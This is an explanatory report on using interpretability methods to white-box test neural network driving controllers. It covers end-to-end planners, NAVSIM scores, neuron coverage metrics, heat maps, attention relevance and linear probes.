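# Interpretability as a route to white-box testing of neural network driving controllers

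## Driving networks and what white-box testing means

A neural network driving controller is a network, or part of one, that outputs a steering command or a planned path for a road vehicle. Engineers train it on recorded driving, using a procedure that adjusts millions of numerical weights until the output resembles what a competent driver did, rather than writing its rules themselves. In software engineering, white-box testing uses knowledge of a system's internals as well as its inputs and outputs. Interpretability research tries to supply that knowledge for neural networks by working out what the numbers inside them represent. How much this research can help test driving controllers is still unsettled, and most of the direct evidence dates from 2026.

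### From modules to a single network

Older driving software is a chain of separate programs. One detects vehicles, pedestrians and lane markings, another predicts where road users will move, and a planner, often with hand-written rules, chooses a path. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026), a study from Mercedes-Benz and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, attributes this design's interpretability to the compact, predefined interfaces between modules. A tester can look at the list of detected objects and see whether the pedestrian is on it. The study also lists drawbacks: errors accumulate down the chain, information gets lost between modules, and the modules' objectives can conflict.

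An end-to-end model is a network trained as a whole to map sensor data to a driving path. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, trace current end-to-end models to a 2016 paper by Bojarski and colleagues, who trained a small network to turn front-camera images into steering commands. Many present models still have parts that one could label perception and planning, but these parts exchange large grids of numbers instead of the lists of objects that older software used. This change is the main difficulty for testers. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, point out that the interfaces that allowed module-level testing disappear, and that debugging becomes a cycle of collecting data and retraining, guided mostly by best guesses.

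Such models already carry passengers. Wayve (2026), a British company that describes its technology as based on end-to-end AI, launched supervised rides with Uber in London on 3 September 2026. Human drivers remain on board (Lewis, 2026, *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London*). Mercedes-Benz has signed a production deal to put the same system in its cars within two years (Lambert, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*). The American robotaxi fleets are much larger. Tesla announced on 2 December 2026 that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, and Waymo had passed 200 million by August (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). These totals do not show how much of the driving a single learned network does, and Tesla did not say whether its total includes supervised miles.

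### How a trajectory-scoring planner picks a path

Much of the feature-level work on driving concerns trajectory-scoring planners, end-to-end models that score many candidate paths and pick the best. Gagvani and colleagues built one for their study, the Simple Monocular Trajectory Scorer (SMTS), which is small enough to follow from input to output.

1. The inputs are one front-camera image, the car's position, velocity and acceleration over the past four seconds, and a route intent (left, right or straight).
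2. A pretrained vision network turns the image into a 32 × 32 grid, with 384 numbers for each cell.
3. The past motion and the route intent become one further list of 384 numbers, the query. Four successive blocks of the network update this query, each time mixing in information from the image grid.
4. From the final query the network generates 50 candidates. Each is a sequence of accelerations and turning rates, which a simple motion model rolls out into 20 positions over the next five seconds.
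5. A scoring head, meaning a small network at the end, gives every candidate a cost: its estimate of how far that path lies from the one the human driver took. The candidate with the lowest cost becomes the plan.

All the information the planner takes from the image passes through the query's 384 numbers, so the query is a convenient place to inspect. Much of the error arises in the scoring step. When Gagvani and colleagues ranked the 50 candidate paths by their true distance from the human path, the scorer's choice came 16.7th on average, so the network had usually generated a better path than the one it selected.

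Other planners differ in what they score. Motzkus and Bernhard study two, GTRS and iPad, which estimate how well each candidate would do on a benchmark's driving score and choose the candidate with the highest estimate. iPad's scoring centres on the overall score. GTRS has a separate head for each component, such as collisions, progress or traffic lights, which helps a tester look for what inside the network changes the collision estimate without examining the other components.

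A vision-language-action model (VLA) reads images, writes text about the scene and outputs actions. One example is NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 34 billion parameters and which NVIDIA compresses to about 2 billion for use in a car. According to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored report on a Japanese industry summit, the in-car design also includes a classical driving stack, and an arbitration layer chooses between it and the model in real time.

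A driving world model predicts how the scene will develop and also plans a path. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) surveys dozens of systems built around such prediction. Among them, DriveLaW feeds a video generator's internal representation directly into the planner, so both the forecast and the path depend on it, while Think2Drive uses the learned model as a simulator for training the planner.

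### Activations, features and why single neurons mislead

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. After training, the weights stay fixed and the activations change with every camera frame.

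A feature is a direction in a layer's activations that corresponds to something the network has learned to detect. A direction is a fixed pattern of proportions across the layer's neurons. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Gagvani and colleagues adopt the usual explanation, superposition, as do Motzkus and Bernhard. Under this explanation, networks often learn more features than a layer has neurons, so the features have to share neurons.

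Suppose a layer of two neurons has to represent three things. A red light produces the activations (1, 0), a wet road (0, 1), and a parked van (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron responds to both red lights and vans, so a tester who labelled it "red light" would be wrong every time a van appeared. The pair (0.7, 0.7) is also ambiguous, since a faint red light on a slightly wet road produces the same activations. This overlap is tolerable if the three seldom occur together. Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo the mixing. They are additional networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

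### Changing an activation and rerunning the network

To find out whether a neuron that is active at red lights causes the car to stop, a tester needs to intervene by changing the neuron's activation, rerunning the rest of the network and observing how the output changes. The neuron's activity at red lights does not establish this on its own.

Suppose two neurons, a and b, are both strongly active at a red light, with a = 0.8 and b = 1.0, and the rest of the network computes the planned speed in metres per second as 12 − 10a + b. The planned speed is then 12 − 8 + 1 = 5. Replacing a with its average over all scenes, say 0.1, raises the planned speed to 12 − 1 + 1 = 12. Restoring a and replacing b with its average, say 0.2, gives 12 − 8 + 0.2 = 4.2. An observer could detect the red light equally well from either neuron, but the slowing depends almost entirely on a.

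Real networks are not linear, so the tester can't read the answer off the weights like this and has to rerun the network. Motzkus and Bernhard use the same procedure on features. For feature i and scoring head h, they compute the average over scenes of |f(z) − f(z with zᵢ set to its mean)|, where z is the list of feature values and f is the head's output. Gagvani and colleagues instead turn a feature up or down by several amounts and track how braking, curvature and sideways displacement respond. Both methods risk pushing the network into a state that no real scene would produce, and the effect measured there may not carry over to the road. Replacing a value with its average disturbs the network less than setting it to zero or an extreme, but it can still produce such a state.

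### Three jobs for a tester

A black-box tester supplies scenes and watches the resulting paths. A white-box tester of ordinary code can also find the branch that handles red lights, write a test that runs it, and check that no other branch overrides it. The manufacturer of a neural network controller has every weight and can record every activation, but this access alone doesn't help the tester, because the network has no such branch to find. Testers need a description of the internals in terms they can use, and interpretability methods have to be judged by whether they provide one.

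Tests of a driving controller serve different purposes, which require different evidence. One purpose is to inspect the decision logic, for example to find out whether a car that stopped at a red light behind another car did so because of the light or the other car. This question matters in practice because Motzkus and Bernhard found that features for a close lead vehicle influence the traffic-light score in GTRS. A correct explanation of individual decisions is enough to inspect the decision logic in this way.

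Testing the logic systematically requires varying the scene, such as a red light with no lead car, a green light with a lead car, night, or rain. Testers also need a measure of completeness to justify when they stop testing. Researchers first proposed counting the neurons that a test set activates.

Constraining the logic is harder still. The tester, or more likely the developer, wants assurance that the network will not select a path through a red light whatever the camera sees, either because the network cannot select one or because a monitor blocks it. An explanation that holds in 95 scenes out of 100 could be very useful for inspection but nearly worthless as a constraint, because a constraint has to hold in scenes nobody has tried.

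### Open loop, closed loop and the two scores

Open-loop evaluation scores planned paths on recorded scenes. The car never follows its own plan, so it never has to recover from its own mistakes. In closed-loop evaluation, the car follows its plan and the scene changes in response, either in a simulator or on a road. This is a better test but more expensive, and simulated camera images still differ from real ones.

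The simplest open-loop score is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in metres between the planned positions and those the human driver actually reached:

ADE = (1/T) Σₜ ‖planned positionₜ − recorded positionₜ‖

where T is the number of future time steps, 20 in the case of SMTS. That planner has an ADE of 1.40 m on its validation scenes, against 1.48 to 1.50 m for the three rivals that Gagvani and colleagues tested.

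Such differences probably don't mean much, because a path can be safe and still lie far from the one the human chose. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) note in *NAVSIM* that about 75% of scenes in nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, are trivial straight driving, and that a "blind" planner with no camera input reached state-of-the-art displacement errors there. Holtz and colleagues compressed the image information that reaches their planner and drove each version through 220 short simulated routes. With compression, the success rate rose from 36% to 57%, while the open-loop path error barely changed, from 1.45 m to 1.43 m. A version with even stronger compression had a worse error, 1.73 m, but still completed more routes (41%) than the original.

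The NAVSIM driver-model score is meant to be a better test that still takes little compute. The planner receives one real moment and produces a four-second path that it cannot revise. A simple simulator moves the car along that path on a map, ten steps a second, while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The scorer then computes sub-scores between 0 and 1. Two papers on driving planners, *iPad* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *FlowR2A* (2026), explain the rules.

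| Sub-score | Rule | Role |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 0 for hitting a road user, 0.5 for a static object, otherwise 1 | Multiplies the total |
| Drivable area | 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable surface, otherwise 1 | Multiplies the total |
| Traffic lights (version 2 only) | 0 if the car enters a red-light zone, otherwise 1 | Multiplies the total |
| Progress | Distance along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely cover | Weight 5 |
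| Time to collision | 0 if holding speed and heading would mean a collision within one second, otherwise 1 | Weight 5 |
| Comfort | 0 if acceleration or jerk exceeds fixed limits, otherwise 1 | Weight 2 |

In version 1 the total is collision × drivable area × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12. A clean path that makes 60% of the possible progress scores (3 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.83, and the same path with one corner of the car over the road edge scores 0. A car that stands still, clear of all traffic, would score 7/12, or 0.58, so the formula penalizes caution only lightly. Scores also depend on the choice of scenes. On the unfiltered data, holding a constant speed and heading scored 79% and human drivers scored 91%. After Dauner and colleagues removed the easy and badly labelled scenes, constant speed and heading scored 22% and human drivers scored 95%.

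*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) presents version 2, which adds the traffic-light rule and terms for driving direction and lane keeping. Version 2 does not penalize a violation that the human driver also committed in the same scene. A scene without a red light automatically scores 1 on the traffic-light rule, so that average can vary only a little. Version 2 also runs a second stage on artificial camera views from positions near the end of the planned path, to test whether the planner can recover from small deviations. Across 83 planners, the two-stage score correlated with closed-loop results at r = 0.89, while displacement error showed almost no correlation. This is encouraging, but the planners received the true positions of other road users and did not have to interpret camera images. Cao and colleagues also had to leave out the traffic-light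 term because the closed-loop simulator does not support it.

Published version 2 scores also come from two implementations, and only the newer one includes the rule about human violations. Scores from the two are not comparable. *DriveFuture* (2026), a paper on a driving world model, marks scores from the older implementation with an asterisk.

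## Neuron coverage as a measure of test completeness

Testers of ordinary software decide when to stop partly by code coverage, the share of a program's code that their tests have run. Take a braking rule of three lines:

```
brake = false
if red_light or obstacle_close:
    brake = true
```

Statement coverage counts the lines that ran at least once. A single test with a red light runs all three, so coverage reaches 100% even though nobody has checked that the car doesn't brake on an empty road. Branch coverage requires the `if` condition to be true in one test and false in another, so the tester has to add a scene with neither a red light nor an obstacle. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tester to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes a third test with an obstacle but no red light. If a programmer had connected `obstacle_close`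 to the wrong sensor, the first two tests could pass and the third would fail. A decision with n independent conditions typically needs n + 1 tests for MC/DC, whereas testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. This helps explain why ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, can call for MC/DC.

Full coverage does not show that the code is correct. The rule above has no line for a pedestrian about to step into the road, and coverage cannot reveal that omission because it only measures whether existing lines ran. Testers learn more from the lines their tests did not run, because they can read each one, work out which scene would run it, and ask which requirement it serves.

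### From lines of code to neurons

The program that runs a neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and every image passes through all of it. Code coverage is therefore complete after one test. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t for at least one input x in the test set T. With N as the set of all neurons:

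neuron coverage = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for some x ∈ T}| / |N|

Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) write in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* that high neuron coverage suggests the tests have exercised more of the network's behaviour, which leaves less room for undetected bugs.

Their survey also gives the weights of a network small enough to work through by hand. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, feed three neurons, which feed three more. Each neuron computes a weighted sum and outputs the sum, or 0 if the sum is negative (ReLU). The sums in the first layer are a = 4x₁ + x₂, b = −2x₂ and c = x₂ − x₁. The sums in the second layer are 2a − 7b + c, 3a + 6b − 5c and −a + 4b + 9c, with a, b and c taken after ReLU.

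| Input (x₁, x₂) | First-layer outputs | Second-layer outputs | Neurons above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1, 0, 1 | 3, 0, 8 | 4 of 6 |
| (1, 0) | 4, 0, 0 | 8, 12, 0 | 3 of 6 |
| Both tests together | | | 5 of 6 |

With t = 0, the two tests reach 83% coverage. The missing neuron is b, which can never become active because −2x₂ is never positive. The two tests therefore achieve the highest possible score, although they are only two corners of the square of possible inputs. Raising the threshold to t = 2 lowers their score to 67%.

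Pei and colleagues compared code coverage with neuron coverage on three driving networks of 844 to 1,560 neurons, which they had trained to predict steering angles from a public set of camera images. Ten randomly chosen images ran every line of code but activated only 2.5%, 3.1% and 3.9% of the neurons, at a threshold of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows that code coverage is useless for a network, but leaves open whether neuron coverage is useful. A lower threshold would probably have produced higher percentages.

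DeepXplore also generates tests. It starts from an image on which several networks agree and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect their outputs. It then adjusts the image step by step to make one network disagree with the others and to activate a previously inactive neuron. The disagreement replaces a human label, since at least one of the networks is probably wrong. From 2,000 starting images, DeepXplore found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each driving network. In one case, slightly darkening a road image changed a network's decision from a correct left turn to a right turn towards the guardrail.

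It is less clear how much neuron coverage contributed. Pei and colleagues ran the search on handwritten digits with and without the coverage term, three times each. The term made the generated images more varied, which they regard as its benefit. But it raised coverage by only about one percentage point, and the search found fewer disagreements with it every time, in one run 776 instead of 871.

The bigger problem for a tester deciding when to stop is that neuron coverage can rise so quickly. Starting from 12 images, DeepXplore covered every neuron outside the fully connected layers of the driving networks in 10 to 12 seconds. It is unlikely that anyone would accept the few resulting images as a complete test of driving.

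### DeepTest and the weather

DeepXplore needs several networks for the same task. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) removed that requirement in DeepTest, which tests one steering network at a time. They tested three networks that had placed well in a public competition, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, on road images altered in nine ways, including changes in brightness, blur, small rotations, fog and rain. A car should steer much the same way when it starts to rain, so a large change in the steering angle points to an error.

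Demanding identical angles would flag harmless differences. Tian and colleagues therefore accept an altered image if

(human angle − network's angle on the altered image)² ≤ λ × MSE

where MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images and λ sets the tolerance. A strong rotation can change the correct angle itself, so for simple alterations they added a second threshold, ε. It excludes any alteration that shifts the network's average error by more than ε. The counts below are for all three networks together, with ε = 0.03 for the simple alterations.

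| Source of the altered images | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 9,018 | 4,448 | 2,801 |
| Rain | 6,133 | 741 | 63 |
| Coverage-guided combinations | 1,148 | 820 | 597 |
| Simple alterations | 23,391 | 330 | 3 |

Tian and colleagues report the total at λ = 5, which is 6,339 errors. They checked these by hand and judged only 130 to be false alarms, so most look like real faults. The total is still a poor measure of how bad the networks were, because it depends heavily on λ and because 4,112 of the errors come from Rambo in fog, which is arguably one weakness counted thousands of times. The errors were useful for repair, since retraining Epoch on foggy and rainy images reduced its mean squared error in fog from 0.18 to 0.10.

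Neuron coverage played a small part in finding these errors. It guided the search for combinations of alterations, which produced 820 of them. Finding the others required only altered images and the consistency rule, both of which a black-box tester could have used. To justify the measure, Tian and colleagues correlated each image's neuron coverage with the steering angle. The correlation was 0.78 for Epoch but −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo. All three are statistically significant, but the last two are too weak to be of much practical use.

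### Finer ways of counting

One obvious objection to neuron coverage is that "on" and "off" are crude descriptions of a number. k-multisection coverage records the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data, divides that range into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach:

k-multisection coverage = Σₙ (sections of neuron n reached by T) / (k × |N|)

In the small network above, the output of neuron a can range from 0 to 5. With k = 5, the two tests produce outputs of 1 and 4, so they cover two of the neuron's five sections, whereas under plain neuron coverage, a is already fully covered. A related measure, neuron boundary coverage, counts outputs that fall outside the training range.

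MC/DC is harder to apply to neural networks. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl et al., 2017) shows that applying it directly is either trivial or impractical, depending on the activation function. If the neurons use a smooth function such as the inverse tangent, the network has no branches and one test satisfies the criterion. If they use ReLU, every neuron is an if-then-else, and the number of possible on/off patterns doubles with each added neuron. Six neurons have up to 64 patterns, and a network the size of DeepXplore's larger driving networks would have up to 2¹⁵⁶⁰.

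Sun and colleagues therefore proposed a looser version. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner, 2022) explains that a tester should check the effect of simpler features on the more complex feature they feed. For one variant, sign-sign coverage, the tester looks for two inputs such that changing from one to the other switches exactly one neuron in a layer on or off and also switches a neuron in the next layer. The two tests in the table above are such a pair. In the first layer only c switches, and in the second layer the second and third neurons switch, so the pair covers two of the nine connections.

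The analogy with code is only approximate even here. Between the same two tests, the output of neuron a falls from 4 to 1, but sign-sign coverage doesn't count this as a change because the output stays above 0. A condition in the braking rule is either true or false, so it can't change partially while a tester varies the other condition.

### Evidence on whether coverage finds faults

By 2022 several groups had checked whether higher coverage leads to better networks or exposes more faults, mostly with discouraging results. Yang, Shi and colleagues (*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, 2022) repeated and extended an earlier experiment by Yan and colleagues on four image datasets, including handwritten digits, house numbers and satellite pictures. They altered training images, kept those that the network misclassified, and separated those that raised coverage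 from those that did not. Then they retrained networks on each group. If coverage picks out the informative tests, the images that raised it should produce better networks.

Neuron coverage had no detectable benefit on eleven measures of quality (p = 0.079 to 0.487). A small benefit remains possible, but not one that a tester could rely on. Searches that followed the network's gradients towards an error, without regard to coverage, uncovered significantly more failures than coverage-driven searches (p < 0.001).

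Pavlitskaya and colleagues chose a task closer to driving, detecting people in crowded scenes. They counted an altered image as a bug if it reduced the detector's score by a set proportion. In a second version of the experiment, the image also had to raise neuron coverage. Retraining on the bugs produced average relative gains of 26% to 64%, depending on the type of robustness, but they found no evidence that the coverage requirement added anything. They also cite Dong and colleagues, who found across 100 networks that high coverage did not imply robustness, and Harel-Canada and colleagues, who found that taking coverage into account led to fewer useful test inputs.

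Defenders of neuron coverage could reply that the early measures were badly designed. Yuan and colleagues argued in 2023 that thresholds discard information and that neurons in a layer work together. They proposed a threshold-free replacement called Neural Coverage (NLC). For a layer of m neurons, NLC adds up the absolute values of all variances and covariances of the neurons' outputs and divides the total by m². The network's score is the sum of its layers' scores.

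Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, doubt that NLC is a coverage measure. Suppose two tests give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10. The variance is 100. Two more tests with outputs +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5, so adding tests has lowered the score. Yuan and colleagues had tried to prevent this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the order of the tests matters. The result is 62.5 if the ±5 tests come first, because all four tests count, but 100 if the ±10 tests come first, because the ±5 tests are then ignored.

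The effect also appears in practice. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. In their experiments, the last layer alone contributed more than 89% of the total. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop, which was the original reason for wanting a coverage measure.

Kim and colleagues also criticise the experiments used to judge coverage measures. Most researchers have looked at how the measures respond to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool the network. Kim and colleagues point out that a test set containing only such rare cases may reveal many faults while leaving most ordinary behaviour untested, so a low coverage score for that set would be correct. This undermines some of Yuan and colleagues' evidence for NLC, but it also weakens the case against coverage,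 because the quality measures Yang and colleagues used also depend on adversarial examples. Kim and colleagues would prefer researchers to insert known faults into networks, or collect real ones, and check whether test sets with higher coverage catch more of them. They note that there is still no comprehensive benchmark of real faults.

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), the newest large study, concerns language models and is more favourable to coverage than most. It evaluated seven measures, leaving out sign-sign coverage because it takes too much computation. To test first whether coverage responds to errors, the study added misspelled or reworded versions of ordinary sentences to the originals, using either versions the model still handled correctly or versions it got wrong. Both additions raised coverage, but the sentences the model got wrong raised it by only 0.32%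 more. Coverage evidently responds to new inputs but hardly at all to whether the model fails on them. Coverage also saturated quickly again. In BERT, a widely used language model, the unaltered sentences alone activated all the neurons counted at a threshold of 0.25, and 83% at 0.75.

Coverage did better as a guide for generating tests. Out of 10,000 randomly altered inputs, 15.89% caused errors. Guiding the search by neuron coverage alone barely raised this, to 16.04%, but adding two measures of out-of-range outputs raised it to 20.45%. This gain is modest but real, and might be worthwhile for a team with spare computing time.

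Ren and colleagues also found that coverage tracks the variety of a test set fairly well. In 26 of 33 combinations of model and measure on classification tasks, a varied test set scored higher than sets of lightly altered copies of a few sentences. They took the assumption that the varied set should rank higher from Yuan and colleagues' design, but Kim and colleagues dispute it because a network can respond quite differently to altered copies of the same sentence. Even if the result holds, a driving tester can check variety more directly by listing the weather, road types and road users in the test set.

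### Neurons without requirements

The main problem with neuron coverage is that a covered neuron corresponds to no requirement, and better formulas are unlikely to solve this. If no test of the braking rule has an obstacle without a red light, MC/DC exposes the gap and the tester knows which scene to add. But a tester who finds that neuron 412 of a driving network has stayed inactive doesn't know whether to look for a cyclist, a shadow or a wet road, or whether any image could activate it.

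Covered neurons are no more informative than uncovered ones. Pei and colleagues justified their measure by arguing that each neuron tends to extract its own feature, though they conceded in a footnote that one cannot always match a neuron to a particular object or property. Superposition makes their assumption doubtful. In the earlier two-neuron example, one picture of a parked van covers both neurons at a threshold of 0.5, so a test set containing that picture scores 100% even if it has no red lights.

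Cheng and colleagues had identified this gap in 2017, the year DeepXplore appeared. They wrote that certifying ordinary software depends on tracing each requirement to the code that implements it. For neural networks, they asked for a counterpart called "neuron-to-feature traceability", in which engineers associate individual neurons with the conditions that activate them. They also proposed replacing MC/DC for networks with formal analysis of safety properties.

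In the case study by Cheng and colleagues, a network with 84 inputs suggested manoeuvres on a highway, and one requirement was that it must never suggest a large leftward velocity while another vehicle is on the left. A test set could activate every neuron in such a network without including that situation. To measure coverage of the requirement, a tester would have to know which internal activity represents a vehicle on the left. Cheng and colleagues reported that techniques such as deconvolution, which projects a neuron's activity back onto the input, only partly provided this understanding. If neurons do share features, examining single neurons was probably the wrong approach, and features may be a better unit to count.

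## Heat maps and linear probes

Before anyone proposed counting neurons, engineers at NVIDIA looked inside a driving network more directly by colouring in the parts of the camera image that seemed to matter most for the steering. These heat maps are still widely used because they are simple to produce. Linear probes take more work because they need labelled data, but engineers can use them to read more specific information from the network's activations, such as the predicted position of another car in two seconds' time.

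### Heat maps of a steering network

In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) made heat maps for PilotNet, the steering network from Bojarski's 2016 paper. PilotNet has five convolutional layers, which respond to local patterns, followed by three fully connected layers, which combine the results into a steering command. Each convolutional layer produces a stack of grids, one for each pattern. To make a heat map, they averaged each layer's stack into a single grid. They then enlarged the last layer's grid to the size of the one before it, multiplied the two cell by cell, and repeated these steps with the result, layer by layer, back to the image.

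Suppose the last averaged grid is a row of two cells, (0, 2), and the one before it has four, (3, 1, 1, 0). Enlarging the shorter row gives (0, 0, 2, 2), and multiplying the two rows cell by cell gives (0, 0, 2, 0). The first cell had the strongest activity in the earlier layer, perhaps because of a sharp edge, but it becomes zero because the later layer did not respond there.

The PilotNet maps looked sensible. They highlighted lane markings, the lower edges of cars and, on roads without markings, parked cars or grass at the roadside. They left out a crosswalk line across the road. Bojarski and colleagues also tested the maps on 200 images. They widened the highlighted regions by 30 pixels and shifted them sideways, leaving the rest of the image in place. This changed the steering command almost as much as shifting the whole image did, and much more than shifting only the background. The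 result is fairly good evidence that the highlighted regions together control the steering. It doesn't show that each highlighted object does, since they all moved at once.

*VisualBackProp* (2016), which describes the method in more detail, reports that it runs in real time. The method is about ten times faster than layer-wise relevance propagation, an established alternative, and produces very similar maps. Some of that speed comes from ignoring the fully connected layers, and *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) points out that the maps may therefore not show what contributes to the output. NVIDIA designed those layers in PilotNet to act as the controller. Two networks with the same convolutional layers would have identical maps even if one steered towards a parked car and the other away from it.

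### Attention maps

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, made the heat map part of the network. Their steering network divides the image into 10 × 20 cells and gives each an attention weight, and the weights add up to 1. It multiplies each cell's activations by the cell's weight before computing the steering command, so a cell with a weight near zero can contribute very little. A high weight is less informative, because later layers may not use the cell's contents. For example, trees and bushes can receive attention when they stand where road signs usually do.

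To find out which highlighted areas influenced the steering prediction, Kim and Canny grouped them into blobs, blanked out each blob in turn and measured how the prediction changed. This intervention separated the blobs that had a real influence from those that didn't. In two driving datasets, 62% and 58% of the blobs were spurious, and removing them made the maps simpler and more accurate.

Newer networks use attention in many layers, and the same problem persists. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, tested PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives a list of nearby objects instead of camera images. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes they removed each object in turn and recorded the change in planned speed, Δv, and the average displacement of the planned path, ADE:

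relevance = max(Δv / 2.0 m/s, ADE / 1.5 m)

An object counts as relevant if the result is greater than 1. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez then compared the relevant objects with those picked out by their attention scores. Recall is the share of relevant objects that were picked out, and precision is the share of picked objects that were relevant. The figures below are for attention summed over all layers.

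| Scene | Recall, one relevant object | Recall, two relevant objects | Precision, one object picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, one lane each way | 98.3% | no such scenes | 27.9% |
| Straight road, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Intersection, one lane each way | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Intersection, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

The recall and precision figures use different cut-offs, each chosen to give the best result, so a tester could not get both at once. In one intersection scene, the scores picked out the car directly ahead, which was leaving the intersection, and missed a vehicle crossing the planned path. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suspect this focus comes from training, because PlanT 2.0 learned from a rule-based driver that sets its speed by the car ahead.

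The low precision may be partly an artefact of how relevance is measured. The thresholds of 2.0 m/s and 1.5 m are high because reordering the list of objects can change PlanT's plan by nearly that much. An object that slows the car by 1.5 m/s therefore counts as irrelevant. Removing one object at a time can also miss influences. If two stopped cars stand one behind the other, the planner may brake for either, so removing just one changes nothing. Neither problem explains the poor recall in scenes with two relevant objects, since removing either one had a large effect on the plan.

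### Sanity checks for heat maps

People often judge a heat map by whether it highlights the things a human would look at. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used two tests on image classifiers to show how misleading this can be. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the map. A map that stays the same when the learned weights are gone can't be showing what the network learned. In the second, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

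The plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, passed both tests. So did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, and its maps did not change however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained network. Integrated gradients, which add up gradients over scaled versions of the image, gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original.

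PilotNet's maps would fail the first steps of the randomisation test by construction, because randomising the three fully connected layers would ruin the steering but leave the maps unchanged.

The tests themselves are open to criticism. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that their results depend on the images used. On specially made images with several objects, only one of which determined the correct label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network. A method can evidently fail on one kind of image and pass on another, so anyone testing a driving network would have to repeat the checks on that network and the relevant road scenes.

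Even a heat map that passed every check would only mark a place in the image. Motzkus and Bernhard make this objection to saliency methods in general, and add that the maps tend to show only the most prominent of several influences. If a traffic light is highlighted, the tester still doesn't know whether the network has registered it as red or green, or as a light for another lane, so the same map could accompany a correct decision or a dangerous one. Later methods produce relevance maps for single features, which help only if the tester already knows what the feature stands for.

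### How a linear probe works

With a linear probe, the tester chooses a property, such as whether there is a pedestrian ahead, and checks whether a simple classifier can predict it from the network's activations.

1. The tester collects scenes in which the answer is known.
2. The driving network processes each scene with its weights fixed, and the tester records the activations of one layer.
3. A training procedure finds weights w and a constant b so that the score w · x + b is positive for activations x from scenes with a pedestrian and negative for the others.
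4. The tester measures the accuracy on new scenes.
5. The tester trains the same kind of probe on the network's raw inputs and compares the two results.

For a layer of two neurons, training might produce the score 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5. The probe then predicts a pedestrian for activations of (0.9, 0.4), which score 0.9, and no pedestrian for (0.3, 0.6), which score −0.5. The weights (2, −1) are a direction in the layer's activations. In effect, the tester has named a feature in advance and then looked for it in the layer.

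The probe has to be simple because a powerful classifier could compute the answer itself. Even a linear probe can compute some answers, which is why the fifth step matters. In two seconds, a car moving at constant velocity will be at its present position plus two seconds times its velocity, a weighted sum that a linear probe could compute from raw position and velocity. Reading the car's future position from the activations therefore shows something about the network only if the probe does better than one trained on the inputs. The new scenes in step four should also come from different drives, since neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. Motzkus and Bernhard held out whole driving logs for this reason.

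Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, isolated single concepts by making simulated road images that differed in one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present. They tested small models that answer questions about images, one of them fine-tuned for driving. To compare questions with different numbers of possible answers, they corrected for guessing:

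corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

With five possible answers, for instance, an accuracy of 60% becomes (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 50%. Probes detected a pedestrian almost perfectly at 5 to 20 metres and less well at 30 to 50 metres. They could hardly detect which way the pedestrian was walking.

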